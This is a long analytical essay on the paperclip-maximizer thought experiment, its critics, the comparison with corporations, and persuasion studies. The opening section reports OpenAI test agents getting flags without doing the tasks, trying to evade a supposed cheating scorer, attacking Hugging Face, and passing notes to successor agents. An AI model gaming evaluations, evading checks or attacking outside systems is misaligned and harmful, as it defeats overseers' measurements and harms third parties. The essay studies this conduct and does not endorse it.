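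Within four hours, according to Greenblatt's summary (2026), they had learned how to work out the flags without doing the tasks. But the agents had read a paper about the test and believed that an automatic scorer would read the records of their work and disqualify any agent that had cheated. They spent the next few days trying to get around this check, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, hoping to find out how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI wasn't using such a check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and received full marks.

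METR had an AI model classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. An agent could give several. Of the 100 agents, 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 in credentials or infrastructure that the group could share, and 21 in helping other agents. For about 60, the main motive was understanding or obtaining the scorer. METR's staff did not have time to check these classifications carefully, so the exact numbers are less reliable than the general pattern.

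The incident is strong evidence of persistence. The agents kept going for days and passed notes to successors when their own time was running out, even though many recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in. But these results may not be typical of language models. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the ones on the board were a small minority, and many of those had impossible tasks. The main model involved was an internal one that OpenAI described as highly persistent.

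It is much less clear whether the agents had one goal. The goal of a high score explains most of what they did, but some of them risked or gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the group. That doesn't rule out a common goal, because a group of paperclip maximizers would also sacrifice one member if this led to more paperclips. Some of the agents that volunteered also believed they had already disqualified themselves, so they had little to lose. Other behavior is harder to explain with a single goal. One agent refused to take part in the attack because it was malicious. Another, working from a stolen connection, asked the group whether it could email a researcher for access to a dataset, and dropped the plan when a third agent objected that this would be manipulative. Such scruples rarely changed what the agents did, but a maximizer wouldn't have them.

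The agents sought several of the means that instrumental convergence predicts, including credentials, better internet access and administrator rights, and some wrote that general capabilities would be useful to the group. They often had no clear idea of how the attack would help and hoped to find something useful. But they were all trying to satisfy the same kind of scorer, even though they had different programs to break into, so the incident can't show that systems with very different tasks would seek the same things. Their behavior towards people was also not much like that of the machine in the story. They often reasoned about evading automatic security checks, but METR found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to hide from humans.

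The incident also weakens one of Narayanan and Kapoor's reassurances. Hospitals may be slow to adopt a tool they don't trust, but these agents did serious harm during a test, before anyone had to decide whether to rely on them.

This case is less of a problem for Hägele and colleagues than it may appear, because many of the individual agents were erratic. They made confident predictions that turned out to be wrong, set off false alarms and crashed their own systems. But a group can pursue a target more steadily than its members do. The agents reproduced one another's results and warned others not to repeat a failed experiment. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers from one model reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers, and they expected other kinds of error correction to have a similar effect. They doubted that averaging would work for actions in the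 real world, which a system usually can't undo and try again. The agents partly got around this by letting one of them take a risk while the rest watched.

### What training on longer tasks might change

Amodei says that models become more coherent over long periods as they become more capable, because longer tasks require it. Both this claim and the apparently opposite finding by Hägele and colleagues can be right, because a newer model may finish far more long tasks than an older one while its remaining failures are still scattered.

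Developers who reward finished tasks will also reward persistence, because a system finishes more often if it notices when it has gone off course and returns to the target. Suppose a task has 100 steps, and a system has a 1% chance at each step of making a mistake that ruins the task unless repaired. The system finishes about 37% of the time if it repairs none of these mistakes, and about 90% of the time if it repairs nine out of ten. People want this persistence in an assistant, but it also makes a system with a bad target harder to stop.

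The same training doesn't obviously produce a single goal. Unlike a paperclip maximizer, a system that practices thousands of different tasks has to switch targets with each one. But each task has a score. If "get a high score" is easier to learn than a separate idea of what people want from each task, training could favor it, much as training on CoinRun favored going right. The July agents' attention to the scorer fits this explanation, but it also fits a habit of looking for loopholes.

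Longer tasks could also encourage systems to seek information and access whatever their goal, since both help with so many tasks. Amodei describes this as the usual argument for expecting AI to seek power, but says people have mistaken a vague conceptual argument for proof. That criticism was fair in January 2026, and the events of July make the argument more plausible without proving it. OpenAI says its agents were already using unauthorized message boards during training in May, so training may have rewarded them for it. METR's investigation did not cover how the behavior arose.

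## The story as a description of companies and markets

Some critics think the companies that build AI systems are better examples of paperclip maximizers than the systems themselves. In their view, firms that pursue profit regardless of the harm it does have been such maximizers for centuries. Two science-fiction writers made this case in December 2017.

Ted Chiang's *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017) begins with a variant of the story that Elon Musk had told Vanity Fair. An AI given the task of picking strawberries redesigns itself to do this better, and it might decide that the way to maximize its output is to destroy civilization and cover the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang says most people find this absurd, but a surprising number of technologists don't. He suggests this may be because they are used to tech companies, which would also like to grow exponentially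 and destroy their competitors until they have a monopoly.

Chiang claims that companies fit the description of the machine and, separately, that technologists fear such a machine because they imagine it as being like their own firms. Either claim could be true even if the other is false.

### Why technologists are afraid

Chiang considered a more cynical explanation, that companies such as Google and Facebook warn about superintelligence to distract people from what they do with users' data. He rejected it because Mark Zuckerberg, who had a lot to gain from such a distraction, was fairly complacent about AI. Chiang thought the fears were probably sincere but reflected "the inability of technologists to conceive of moderation as a virtue".

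If Chiang's explanation is right, AI could still be dangerous. A burglar might fit strong locks to his own door because he assumes that everyone steals. That is a poor reason, but you would have to check the local crime figures to find out whether his street is safe. Chiang's explanation does weaken one kind of evidence. If Musk would fear AI whether or not it was dangerous, nobody should cite his fear as a reason to worry or to relax, and the strength of the arguments and experiments is unchanged.

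The explanation also fits the history badly. Wiener described his bottle factory in 1960, and Omohundro's example was a robot built only to play chess. Chiang writes that superintelligence is so poorly defined that one could just as easily imagine a benevolent genie, or a mathematician who spends all its time proving theorems too abstract for humans to understand. The mathematician is a poor counterexample, because Minsky's imagined machine was also a mathematician, and it consumed the Earth to build computers for its proof. Minsky's reasoning doesn't draw on anyone's experience of running a startup.

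Chiang gave two brief reasons for doubting the danger. The first was that the techniques behind AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself within days to play Go better than anyone, were no use for physical tasks, and that a robot able to cook eggs in a stranger's kitchen was still far off. This was a fair point about one program in 2017, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 needed no bodies to do it. He also thought a superintelligence should realize that covering the planet in strawberry fields was in nobody's interest, including its own. This is close to Pinker's objection and has the same weakness, since covering the planet in strawberry fields would be in the interest of a machine whose only goal was strawberries.

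In the mathematician Olle Häggström's (2018) summary of Chiang's argument, superintelligent AI and capitalism both relentlessly optimize for something that doesn't quite match human well-being, but only capitalism is a real danger because only capitalism exists at present. Häggström called the conclusion a non sequitur. His summary leaves out Chiang's technical doubts, but he is right about the logic, because something that doesn't exist yet can still be dangerous once it does. If anything, the similarity should make people more worried about AI, since the harm ordinary managers do by pursuing a bad measure is a reason to be careful about giving one to something more capable.

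In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), the blogger Scott Alexander called the comparison "a good point" and thought Chiang should have taken it further. Evolution optimizes for reproductive fitness and politics for electability, so capitalism is one case among several. On this view, companies and AI are two examples of the same problem, and there is no need to choose which is the real one.

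### Companies as slow AI

The other writer was Charles Stross, who gave a keynote at a hackers' congress in Leipzig. The published text, *Dude, you broke the future!* (Stross, 2018), calls corporations "very old, very slow AIs". Stross dates the invention of artificial intelligence to some time between 1553 and 1844, the year a British law let people create a company by paying a fee. He describes Musk's own companies as maximizers, with Tesla maximizing batteries, SpaceX payloads in orbit and Solar City solar panels. He says all companies share an underlying "implicit paperclip-maximizer goal" of generating revenue, because a company without any goes bust or becomes part of a bigger one. Mishra (2025), in *Corporations as Paperclip Maximizers*, counts the talk among the pieces of writing that made him rethink things.

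Stross uses the vocabulary loosely. He says revenue is an instrumental goal, as vital to companies as breathing is to mammals, whereas paperclips are the machine's final goal. Mammals also need only enough air and don't try to breathe as much as possible. An orchestra needs revenue too, which is a good example of instrumental convergence but doesn't make the orchestra a maximizer of anything. Tesla isn't a battery maximizer either, because a real one would keep making batteries at a loss for as long as it could.

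His argument is better when he looks at several industries together. He admits that carmakers alone are not a pure paperclip maximizer, but he thinks we start to see the outline of one when we also consider the oil, road-building and insurance industries. He cites the World Health Organization's figure of about 1.25 million traffic deaths a year and describes these deaths as a side effect of the drive to sell cars. This preserves an important part of the original story: enormous harm doesn't require anyone to intend it.

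Crooked Timber's *Shoggoths amongst us* (2023) extends the idea from companies to whole markets. It borrows a description of the market and bureaucracy as vast, inhuman systems for processing information, with no humanlike purpose but "an implacable drive" to expand. It isn't obvious where a market would get a drive, since it has no managers and no accounts. Competition is one possible source. Suppose two firms start out the same size and reinvest everything they earn. One grows by 10% a year. The other grows by 8%, because it spends some of its income on polluting less. After 50 years the dirtier firm has about 71% of their combined business:

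1.10⁵⁰ ÷ (1.10⁵⁰ + 1.08⁵⁰) ≈ 117 ÷ (117 + 47) ≈ 0.71

The market has moved towards pollution even though neither firm set out to maximize anything. A market can therefore seem to pursue a single goal more than the companies in it do. But a law that made both firms pay for clean equipment would remove the advantage of polluting, and people can pass such a law without changing either firm's goals.

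### How closely a company matches the machine

A company has something close to a single measure, because its accounts express very different activities in one currency. That measure can displace the purpose it was supposed to serve, as in the paperclip story. In his 2017 talk *Dude you broke the Future*, Stross used advertising as an example. Nobody can look at ads for more than the 168 hours in a week, so companies compete to find out what holds people's attention. Social networks then show people whatever they react to, and a public hanging may hold their attention better than a couple kissing. Keeping people looking at the screen replaces the service's original purpose of helping them keep up with friends.

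But few companies are as single-minded as the machine. Stross says they have "multiple agendas": their stated purpose, profit, expansion, and the wishes of whoever is in charge. Summaries tend to drop this qualification. O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2018) summarizes his talk as saying that corporations are already "the runaway artificial entity with a single goal". Chiang's essay was also simplified. He asked companies to rethink how they practice capitalism, not to abandon it, but Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization* (2017) blames predatory capitalism for that destruction in its headline.

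A company has multiple agendas partly because the people who make its decisions don't receive most of its profits. Suppose a crime would earn a firm $100 million and the executive who arranged it a $1 million bonus. She may well refuse if she would be the one to go to prison, but a machine designed only to maximize the firm's profit would weigh the $100 million against the fine.

Companies are fairly similar to the paperclip maximizer in how they resist correction. They pay lobbyists and sometimes bribe officials, and industries can capture the bodies that regulate them. Stross's example is Ajit Pai, a former lawyer for the telephone company Verizon who became head of the US agency that regulates it, though regulators need people who understand a complicated industry, and most of those people have worked in it. But companies don't defend themselves nearly as well as the machine would. A board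 can dismiss the chief executive, and the owners can sell the factories and move into another business. Companies are also poor at surviving. By Stross's figures, the typical life of a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, fell from 60 years in the 1950s to under 20.

Companies resemble the machine most in acquiring resources. Chiang's startup wants the whole market, and Stross connects mass car ownership to the military occupation of oil-producing countries. But a company buys most of what it uses from people who can refuse to sell, and it often returns money to shareholders when it can't find a good use for it. The machine in the story would trade too, but only until force served its goal better. Most companies in countries with working courts would lose more than they gained by using force.

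Law and competition are therefore a large part of what makes companies tolerable. Chiang considers these controls so weak in the technology industry that he compares its companies to the imagined AI with no usable off switch. Stross has a higher opinion of regulators. He credits regulation with much of the improvement in cars since the 1950s, when seat belts weren't standard, but he also gives examples of how slow it can be. The EU's rule on website cookies, which would have been useful in the mid-1990s, arrived in 2011. Uber had existed for eight years and spread around the world before Europe's highest court ruled that it was a taxi service.

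The machine in the story is not held back by courts or by rivals of its own size. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom thought it quite possible that the first superintelligence would have no rival and could thwart any attempt to stop it. Stross sees little evidence that humanlike AI is coming soon, but he says legal controls work even worse against "true AIs" because the AIs change too fast for the law to keep up. On that point, his comparison gives a reason to fear the software more than the companies.

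### Are companies superintelligent?

Bostrom anticipated part of this argument on the first page of the 2003 paper, where he says that corporations are not superintelligences because they are not integrated enough to count as a single "intellect" and do much worse than individual people in many fields. He says the same of the scientific community, and points out that nobody can have a real-time conversation with it. He accepts that companies can do intellectual work that no individual could. He also doesn't exclude them because of what they are made of, since his definition would allow a superintelligence to consist of networked computers or even living brain tissue.

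In his 2014 book, Bostrom used separate terms for superintelligence that comes from speed, from better thinking, and from many minds working together, which he called collective superintelligence. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* says companies come closest to the collective kind, but that Bostrom reserves the term for systems much more powerful than any human group today. The dispute over whether companies are superintelligent is therefore partly about where to set the threshold, and a company could in principle cross it by becoming far more capable.

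Hiring more people might not be enough, though. Rob Miles, who made the stamp-collector video, argues in *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation* that specialists working together are superhumanly broad in their abilities, but not superhumanly clever at any one thing. The design of an airliner can be split into thousands of jobs, which no single engineer could do alone. A brilliant strategy is harder to split up. If each employee has a 1% chance of thinking of it, there is a 63% chance that at least one of a hundred working independently will, though someone still has to recognize it. If the strategy is beyond all of them, a thousand employees will do no better than ten. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat tens of thousands of people who voted on each of their moves.

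The company version leaves out a mind that people can't outthink or control, which is what allows the paperclip machine to kill everyone. Even a ruthless company has to plan at human speed, using ideas that people outside it can also have. The company version also does little to explain how a machine might acquire a goal that nobody chose. People set up companies to make money, so the nearest equivalent is outer misalignment, in which the chosen goal is itself flawed.

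### Companies that need people

People draw opposite conclusions from comparing companies to paperclip maximizers. Wei, in *The singularity already happened*, quotes a blogger who says "we already have one of those" but credits profit-seeking firms with adding a lot of value to the world, along with the harm they cause. An optimist could argue that paperclip maximizers aren't so bad if these firms are examples of them.

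The AI researcher Jessica Taylor explains what is wrong with this in *Non-superintelligent paperclip maximizers are normal* (2023). She borrows another blogger's story about an alien called Fnargl, who comes to Earth to collect as much gold as he can in a thousand years. He is invulnerable and can kill anyone by snapping his fingers. Sending everybody to the gold mines would not serve him best, because miners need food and shovels, and they would dig faster with machinery that somebody has to build. He gets more gold by letting people run a normal economy and taxing them in gold. He would even want fair courts, because people get more done when they aren't squabbling or afraid of sudden death. The original blogger concluded that Fnargl's interests fit ours rather well. Taylor finds that more speculative, but agrees that a ruler who cares only about gold would still have reason to build much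 of what people want.

Taylor sees the same pattern in ordinary life. Bitcoin rewards people for solving puzzles of no interest in themselves, which leads to more computer manufacturing. Number theorists pursue results that are rarely useful, but their work has helped produce modern cryptography. A shared measure, even an arbitrary one, makes it easier for people to work together. Taylor thinks companies are less like paperclip maximizers than these examples are, because people designed the laws that govern companies partly around human values. One reader objected that companies can bend those laws by lobbying.

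All of this depends on Fnargl needing people. Suppose people mine 100 tonnes of gold a year for him and he has to leave them 30 to live on, so he keeps 70. If machines could mine 90 tonnes and cost him only 10 to run, he would keep 80 and no longer need people, though his goal and his attitude to us would be the same. A superintelligence could do without human help from the start, and Taylor expects it would also want to limit what people could do, to stop them competing with it for resources.

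Taylor suggests that worries about automation are partly worries about this change happening to companies. Stross had already remarked that a company keeps employees only as long as they can do the job. If AI agents did most of the work, the company would have the same measure of success but fewer people who could refuse an order, resign or talk to a journalist. It would still need customers and face rivals and the courts, but many rivals would be automating too.

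## What the example gains and costs in public argument

Few arguments about AI are as easy to reuse as the paperclip story, even for someone who thinks it is wrong. Mark O'Connell spent months listening to people who feared AI for his book *To Be a Machine* (2017), and he has never believed the story. Yet he ended his September 2026 column in The Irish Times by calling today's technology industry "a paper clip maximiser" that treats human lives as raw material for profit. He had explained the story in a few sentences near the top and could count on readers to remember it.

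### What the story does well

The story is short, but its defenders care more that it doesn't require the machine to be malicious or conscious. Films have taught people to expect a killer machine to hate us, or to become conscious and resent its masters. IFLScience corrects this under its headline: "An AI doesn't have to be evil to end up destroying us all." Toby Walsh, who thinks the scenario very unlikely, made the same point to readers of CNA when he wrote, "It's not personal." Because the machine doesn't have to be conscious either, even someone who is certain that computers will never feel anything can follow every step.

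Paperclips are also politically neutral, so nobody takes the story as an attack on a cause they support. An argument that listeners can check for themselves also depends less on who makes it, which matters because people distrust different messengers. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July, in which participants turned a dial to rate a script as they heard it. The script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

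The neutrality doesn't last long, though. O'Connell needed only one sentence to turn the machine into a symbol of capitalism.

The example is easy to tell, which has drawbacks as well as benefits. A humanities scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that the "wonderful stories" in books by Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark make advanced AI very easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there.

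### It sounds absurd

O'Connell calls the story "deliberately absurd" and writes that he "personally didn't buy it", but he doesn't say which step of the argument fails. He was interested in the kind of mind that would come up with it, and he saw in it a rationalism that could amount to "a kind of madness" if taken to extremes. This is a drawback of the example, because its absurdity led an intelligent listener to stop examining the argument and start examining the people who made it.

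He does have a reason for distrusting AI companies that talk about the apocalypse. A product that could wipe out humanity must also be able to do extraordinary and profitable things, so the warnings help attract investors. This motive may explain some of what executives say in 2026, but it can't explain why Bostrom used the example in 2003, when nobody had such a product to sell.

Some people inside the industry react the same way. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told Gulf News (*Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity’s end*) that the arguments for such doomsday scenarios are "sci-fi" and appeal to "a certain childish style of thinking".

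A defender can answer that good thought experiments often have absurd premises. Erik Larson gives examples in his October 2026 essay for Engelsberg Ideas. Leibniz imagined walking around inside a thinking machine as if it were a mill, and finding only parts pushing against other parts. Einstein wondered at 16 what he would see if he could run alongside a beam of light. Both scenarios are impossible, but nobody thinks that refutes the thought experiments.

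But Larson argues that thought experiments like the paperclip maximizer "tell us less about artificial intelligence than about our own intuitions and fears". His examples suggest that this is true when a thought experiment leads to nothing we can check. Newton, watching an apple fall, asked whether the same force was pulling on the Moon, and this led to a number he could check. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's center as the apple is, so if gravity weakens with the square of the distance, the Moon's acceleration towards the Earth should be about 1/3,600 of the apple's, and it is. Leibniz's mill leads to no such check. Someone who imagines walking through the mill and finds no mind there has reported an intuition, which a materialist is free to reject.

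The paperclip maximizer is somewhere between the two. The example shows that a clever machine need not be good, unless someone can find a contradiction in it. Experiments such as CoinRun can test the idea that training may produce a goal nobody chose. Larson is right that imagining the machine more vividly can't show how likely it is, and that a person who feels sure of disaster after hearing the story has mostly learned about their own fears.

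*Our Future Is Being Devoured By Feral Thought Experiments* makes a related complaint about writing on the Singularity, the idea that advanced AI will abruptly transform history. Such writing treats it as settled that either we will master the machines or they will master us, and then interprets the present in that light. The post objects that "we actually can't see the future of AI". This is fair criticism of anyone who uses the paperclips as a forecast. But a listener can just as easily make the opposite mistake, correctly concluding that nobody will ever build a paperclip maximizer and taking this as a reason not to worry about AI at all.

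### It suggests the wrong cure

A law paper, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), uses the paperclip maximizer to illustrate "catastrophic consequences from misinterpretation" and claims that a misaligned system may harm people "simply out of a lack of proper understanding of context". But the machine in the thought experiment becomes more dangerous, not safer, as it understands people better, because it can then deceive them. A regulator who accepted the paper's diagnosis might require developers to test whether their models understand what users mean, and a deceptive model would pass that test.

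In the example's defense, Bostrom's book blames a badly chosen goal, and such goals do cause harm. The wrong diagnosis also may not affect policy much. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues for an international obligation to regulate AI, not for clearer instructions. In the focus groups, participants supported all six policies Engagious put to them, whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. The policies included government testing of AI systems and a duty on companies to report worrying incidents.

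Another of the six was a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. People's reaction to it could depend on which version of the story they know. Someone who has heard only that a machine misunderstood an order will probably find the switch reassuring, while someone who has also heard that the machine would have a reason to prevent its own shutdown might ask whether the switch would still work when anyone tried to use it.

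### People attack the logistics

Walsh objects in CNA that the story "confuses intelligence with power". Turning the planet into paperclip factories would require planning permission. If the machine got it, there would be a public outcry, interest groups would go to court, and environmental activists would block the bulldozers.

Taken literally, this misses the premise. The machine in the story knows about planning law and bulldozers, which is why it behaves well until nobody can stop it. A machine that a planning committee could defeat would not be a superintelligence of the kind Bostrom described. Walsh's own comparison also does little to support him. He calls data centers a present-day version of the paperclip scenario and says people are increasingly pushing back against them, but companies are still building them.

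This reply makes the machine unstoppable by definition, so it can't show that a real one would be. Walsh's general point still holds, since very clever people often fail to get their way. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a list from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, handles this better than the story does. One of its arguments states as a separate premise that AI systems will be highly competent "and so gain the power to achieve their goals", so a critic can see exactly where to object. Hanania's *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?* also starts from the paperclip story, but the question in its title is harder than Walsh's, because the Chinese Communist Party has an army and would not wait for a court to rule.

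A more realistic account of how the machine wins doesn't solve the problem. Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation from Anthropic made headlines in September, admitted on X that he needed to get better at explaining how the disaster would happen. He found it "very difficult to convey specific scenarios", according to Gulf News. Avoiding specifics doesn't work either. Walsh ranks "We'll never know" as the least likely of his five scenarios and calls it an annoying catch-22.

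Yudkowsky and Soares wrote a detailed scenario for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* describes it as one in which an AI releases a virus that seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers, knowing that people will turn to it for cures. People then give the AI power willingly. But the detail lets a critic dispute the virology, and Yudkowsky and Soares have to explain that they are describing only one possibility.

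Some invented numbers show why the two sides talk past each other. Suppose a scenario has six steps, and each has a 50% chance of happening if the earlier ones do:

- chance of this exact scenario: 0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6%
- chance of at least one of 50 such scenarios, if they are independent: 1 − (1 − 0.5⁶)⁵⁰ ≈ 54%

A skeptic who hears one scenario is right to find it improbable, while someone worried about AI is thinking about all the others. But the second figure is far too high, because the scenarios are not independent. Nearly all of them need an AI that can turn intelligence into power, and if it can't, they all fail. The objection about power therefore deserves a serious answer, whereas the one about planning permission rules out only one route of many.

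### A chatbot seems to refute it

Anyone can now ask a chatbot whether it would turn the Earth into paperclips, and it will say no. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) ran a similar test. It told a model that it was a superintelligent AI with robot bodies, that its task was to make as many paperclips as possible, and that it had to comply with user requests. The model could either take over the world economy or make paperclips "within reasonable resources". It chose the second option, even when told that the human race would die unless it chose the first. The paper grants that this doesn't prove the scenario impossible, but suggests that its "Paperclip Paradox" may point to problems with the orthogonality thesis.

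A machine that chooses the reasonable option in a test doesn't disprove the orthogonality thesis, because the thesis allows for kind machines too. The test also can't distinguish a kind machine from a maximizer waiting for a chance to pursue its goal, since both would choose the reasonable option.

As Barnett argued, the chatbot's answer does count against the version in which the machine takes an order too literally. That is probably the version most people have heard, so the whole example looks refuted even though the answer refutes only that version.

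In *Screaming in a windowless van*, Brown relays a more careful version of the objection from a writer with experience in AI. The writer says the paperclip maximizer makes sense as a system trained by trial and error on a reward that leaves too much out. But the writer adds that such training has only worked in small worlds like video games, and that language models are built differently. This objection is somewhat weaker now that developers also train language models by trial and error.

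### Squiggles, King Midas and human evolution

People who are tired of these misunderstandings have proposed other examples. Each explains something that the paperclips don't explain well but is likely to cause some new confusion.

| Example | What it explains well | What people may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | a dull goal can lead to disaster without malice | somebody gave a foolish order |
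| Squiggles | nobody asked for the goal | the AI is broken, or the danger depends on exotic technology |
| King Midas | a wish can leave out what matters most | a wiser wish would be safe |
| Human evolution | selecting for one thing can produce a creature that wants another | AIs will have human drives |

Only the misreading of the paperclips is well documented. The others are guesses based on what each example leaves out.

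"Squiggle" removes the factory owner from the story, which is why LessWrong's editors adopted it. *Squiggle Maximizer* also describes the machine as one that could be "designed competently and without malice", so readers needn't blame stupid engineers. But most people don't know what a molecular squiggle is or why anything would want one, so if the main problem with paperclips is that they sound absurd, squiggles make it worse.

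Most people already know the story of King Midas, which gives it an advantage as an example. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) presents the paperclip story as a modern version of the myth, with people turning into paperclips as Midas's loved ones turned into gold. The myth fits only Russell's worry about incomplete objectives. The gold doesn't resist when Midas changes his mind, and in the usual ending a god lets him wash the curse away in a river. Teaching to the test, a more ordinary example from the same paper, may be better. It involves no magic, and teachers who concentrate on exam scores at the expense of understanding aren't fools.

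Researchers take Russell's worry seriously when someone simply describes it to them. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gave AI researchers a summary of his argument. Of those who answered, 54% called the problem very important or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. They did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems. The survey tested only one wording, so it can't show that Russell's was especially persuasive.

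The comparison with evolution is the best of these for explaining goals that nobody chose, since contraception is a familiar example of people not wanting what evolution selected them for. Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), a podcast episode with Soares, applies the idea to AI systems that are "grown" rather than "crafted" and discusses how far the analogy holds. It might not hold fully, because evolution couldn't inspect a brain or stop to correct a mistake, and developers can at least try. An optimist can also point out that there are eight billion of us, so we still reproduce fairly successfully, as evolution selected us to do. Evolution is also politically contentious, since a sizable minority of Americans reject it as an account of human origins.

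The last three examples leave out the machine that hides its plans and protects itself, so a speaker who drops the paperclip example has to explain instrumental convergence some other way.

### What experiments on persuasion have found

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report the largest experiments on how people respond to this kind of message. They ran three experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw no headlines. The others saw five, with short introductory texts, about either AI as a threat to humanity's existence, AI's immediate harms or AI's benefits. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times, so that the headlines shown to each group would differ in content but not in tone.

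The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as modestly more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether such headlines distract people from present harms like bias and job losses, and they found no consistent sign that they do. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk did rate the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. There was no drop in the third and largest study.

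This is good evidence against critics' charge that stories like the paperclip maximizer are a distraction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical review, also finds the charge largely unsupported. But as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, an experiment on individuals does not show how such stories affect funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. Ministers have limited time for meetings, even if newspaper readers can worry about two things at once.

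The closest thing to a contest between arguments is much smaller, and its organizers call it "scrappy". AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls in 2024 of about 570 Americans in total. Participants estimated the probability that advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power, read one of eleven arguments, and estimated it again. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average rise was about 1.3%.

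One of the eleven arguments was a decoy, claiming only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling, so finding an argument about AI compelling may be weak evidence of having followed it. The argument closest to the paperclip story, about competent agents whose goals conflict with human welfare, raised estimates less than arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of control. In the first poll, which listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and only 7 raised them. Newspapers often print the paperclip example next to a rebuttal, which may also lower readers' estimates.

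Campaigners have found a similar lack of enthusiasm for messages about existential risk. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages drawn from a pool of 18, and asked which was most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and existential risk came last of six themes. The method only ranks messages against one another, so the low-ranked ones may still have had some effect. The paper suggests that people avoid reminders of death and struggle with dangers they can't relate to their own lives. The paperclip maximizer uses a familiar object, but it describes a danger nobody has experienced.

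Longer exposure seems to have a larger effect. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard event where Soares gave a 13-minute talk and then discussed it for about 50 minutes. Among the 89 who answered both surveys, the mean estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Nine of the 15 who had known a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. The study had no control group, the audience had chosen to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the speaker co-wrote the paper.

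The experts at Harvard contrast with those in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), which finds that AI experts who know least about safety research are also the least worried. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may seek out the arguments and then be hard to persuade any further.

The most suggestive result comes from Engagious's August focus groups, where the firm replaced the three executives' warnings with an account of a real event, the attack on Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard about the attack, and many were horrified. The firm reports that the change had "a sizable persuasive effect", including on people who would earlier have dismissed catastrophe as conjecture. But it gives no figures, and it also changed other parts of the script, including by admitting that the danger sounds like science fiction. Participants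 responded by mentioning *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*, but the resemblance didn't seem to make them stop listening.

### A test of the paperclip story itself

None of these studies tested the paperclip maximizer, so nobody knows whether it persuades people better than the alternatives or misleads them more. A fairly simple trial could find out. Researchers would randomly assign people to read one of seven texts of equal length:

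- a factory owner orders the machine to make paperclips
- a company trains an AI for medical research, and it ends up wanting paperclips
- the machine wants paperclips, with no explanation
- King Midas, applied to AI
- human evolution, applied to AI
- the attack on Hugging Face
- AI and music production, as a control

Everyone would then answer the same questions. Some would test comprehension, such as whether the machine knew that people would object, whether clearer instructions would have prevented the disaster, and whether a machine that only proved theorems could also be dangerous. The second is useful because its right answer depends on the text. Others would measure concern, all in the same answer format, because AI Impacts found that people gave much lower probabilities when they chose from buttons. The last would ask people to choose between remedies, such as clearer instructions,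 more testing, an off switch and slower development. Half of each group would also read Walsh's objection about planning permission, to see which texts hold up against a rebuttal.

If 40% of one group chose clearer instructions and 50% of another did, the researchers would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Seven groups would require roughly 2,700 people, a quarter of the number Hoes and Gilardi recruited. Comparing every pair of texts, or looking separately at those who read the rebuttal, would require more people.

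It would be worth contacting everybody again two weeks later and asking them to retell what they had read. This would test the defenders' strongest claim, that people remember the paperclips. It would also show how many people add a boss who ordered the paperclips when the version they read had none.
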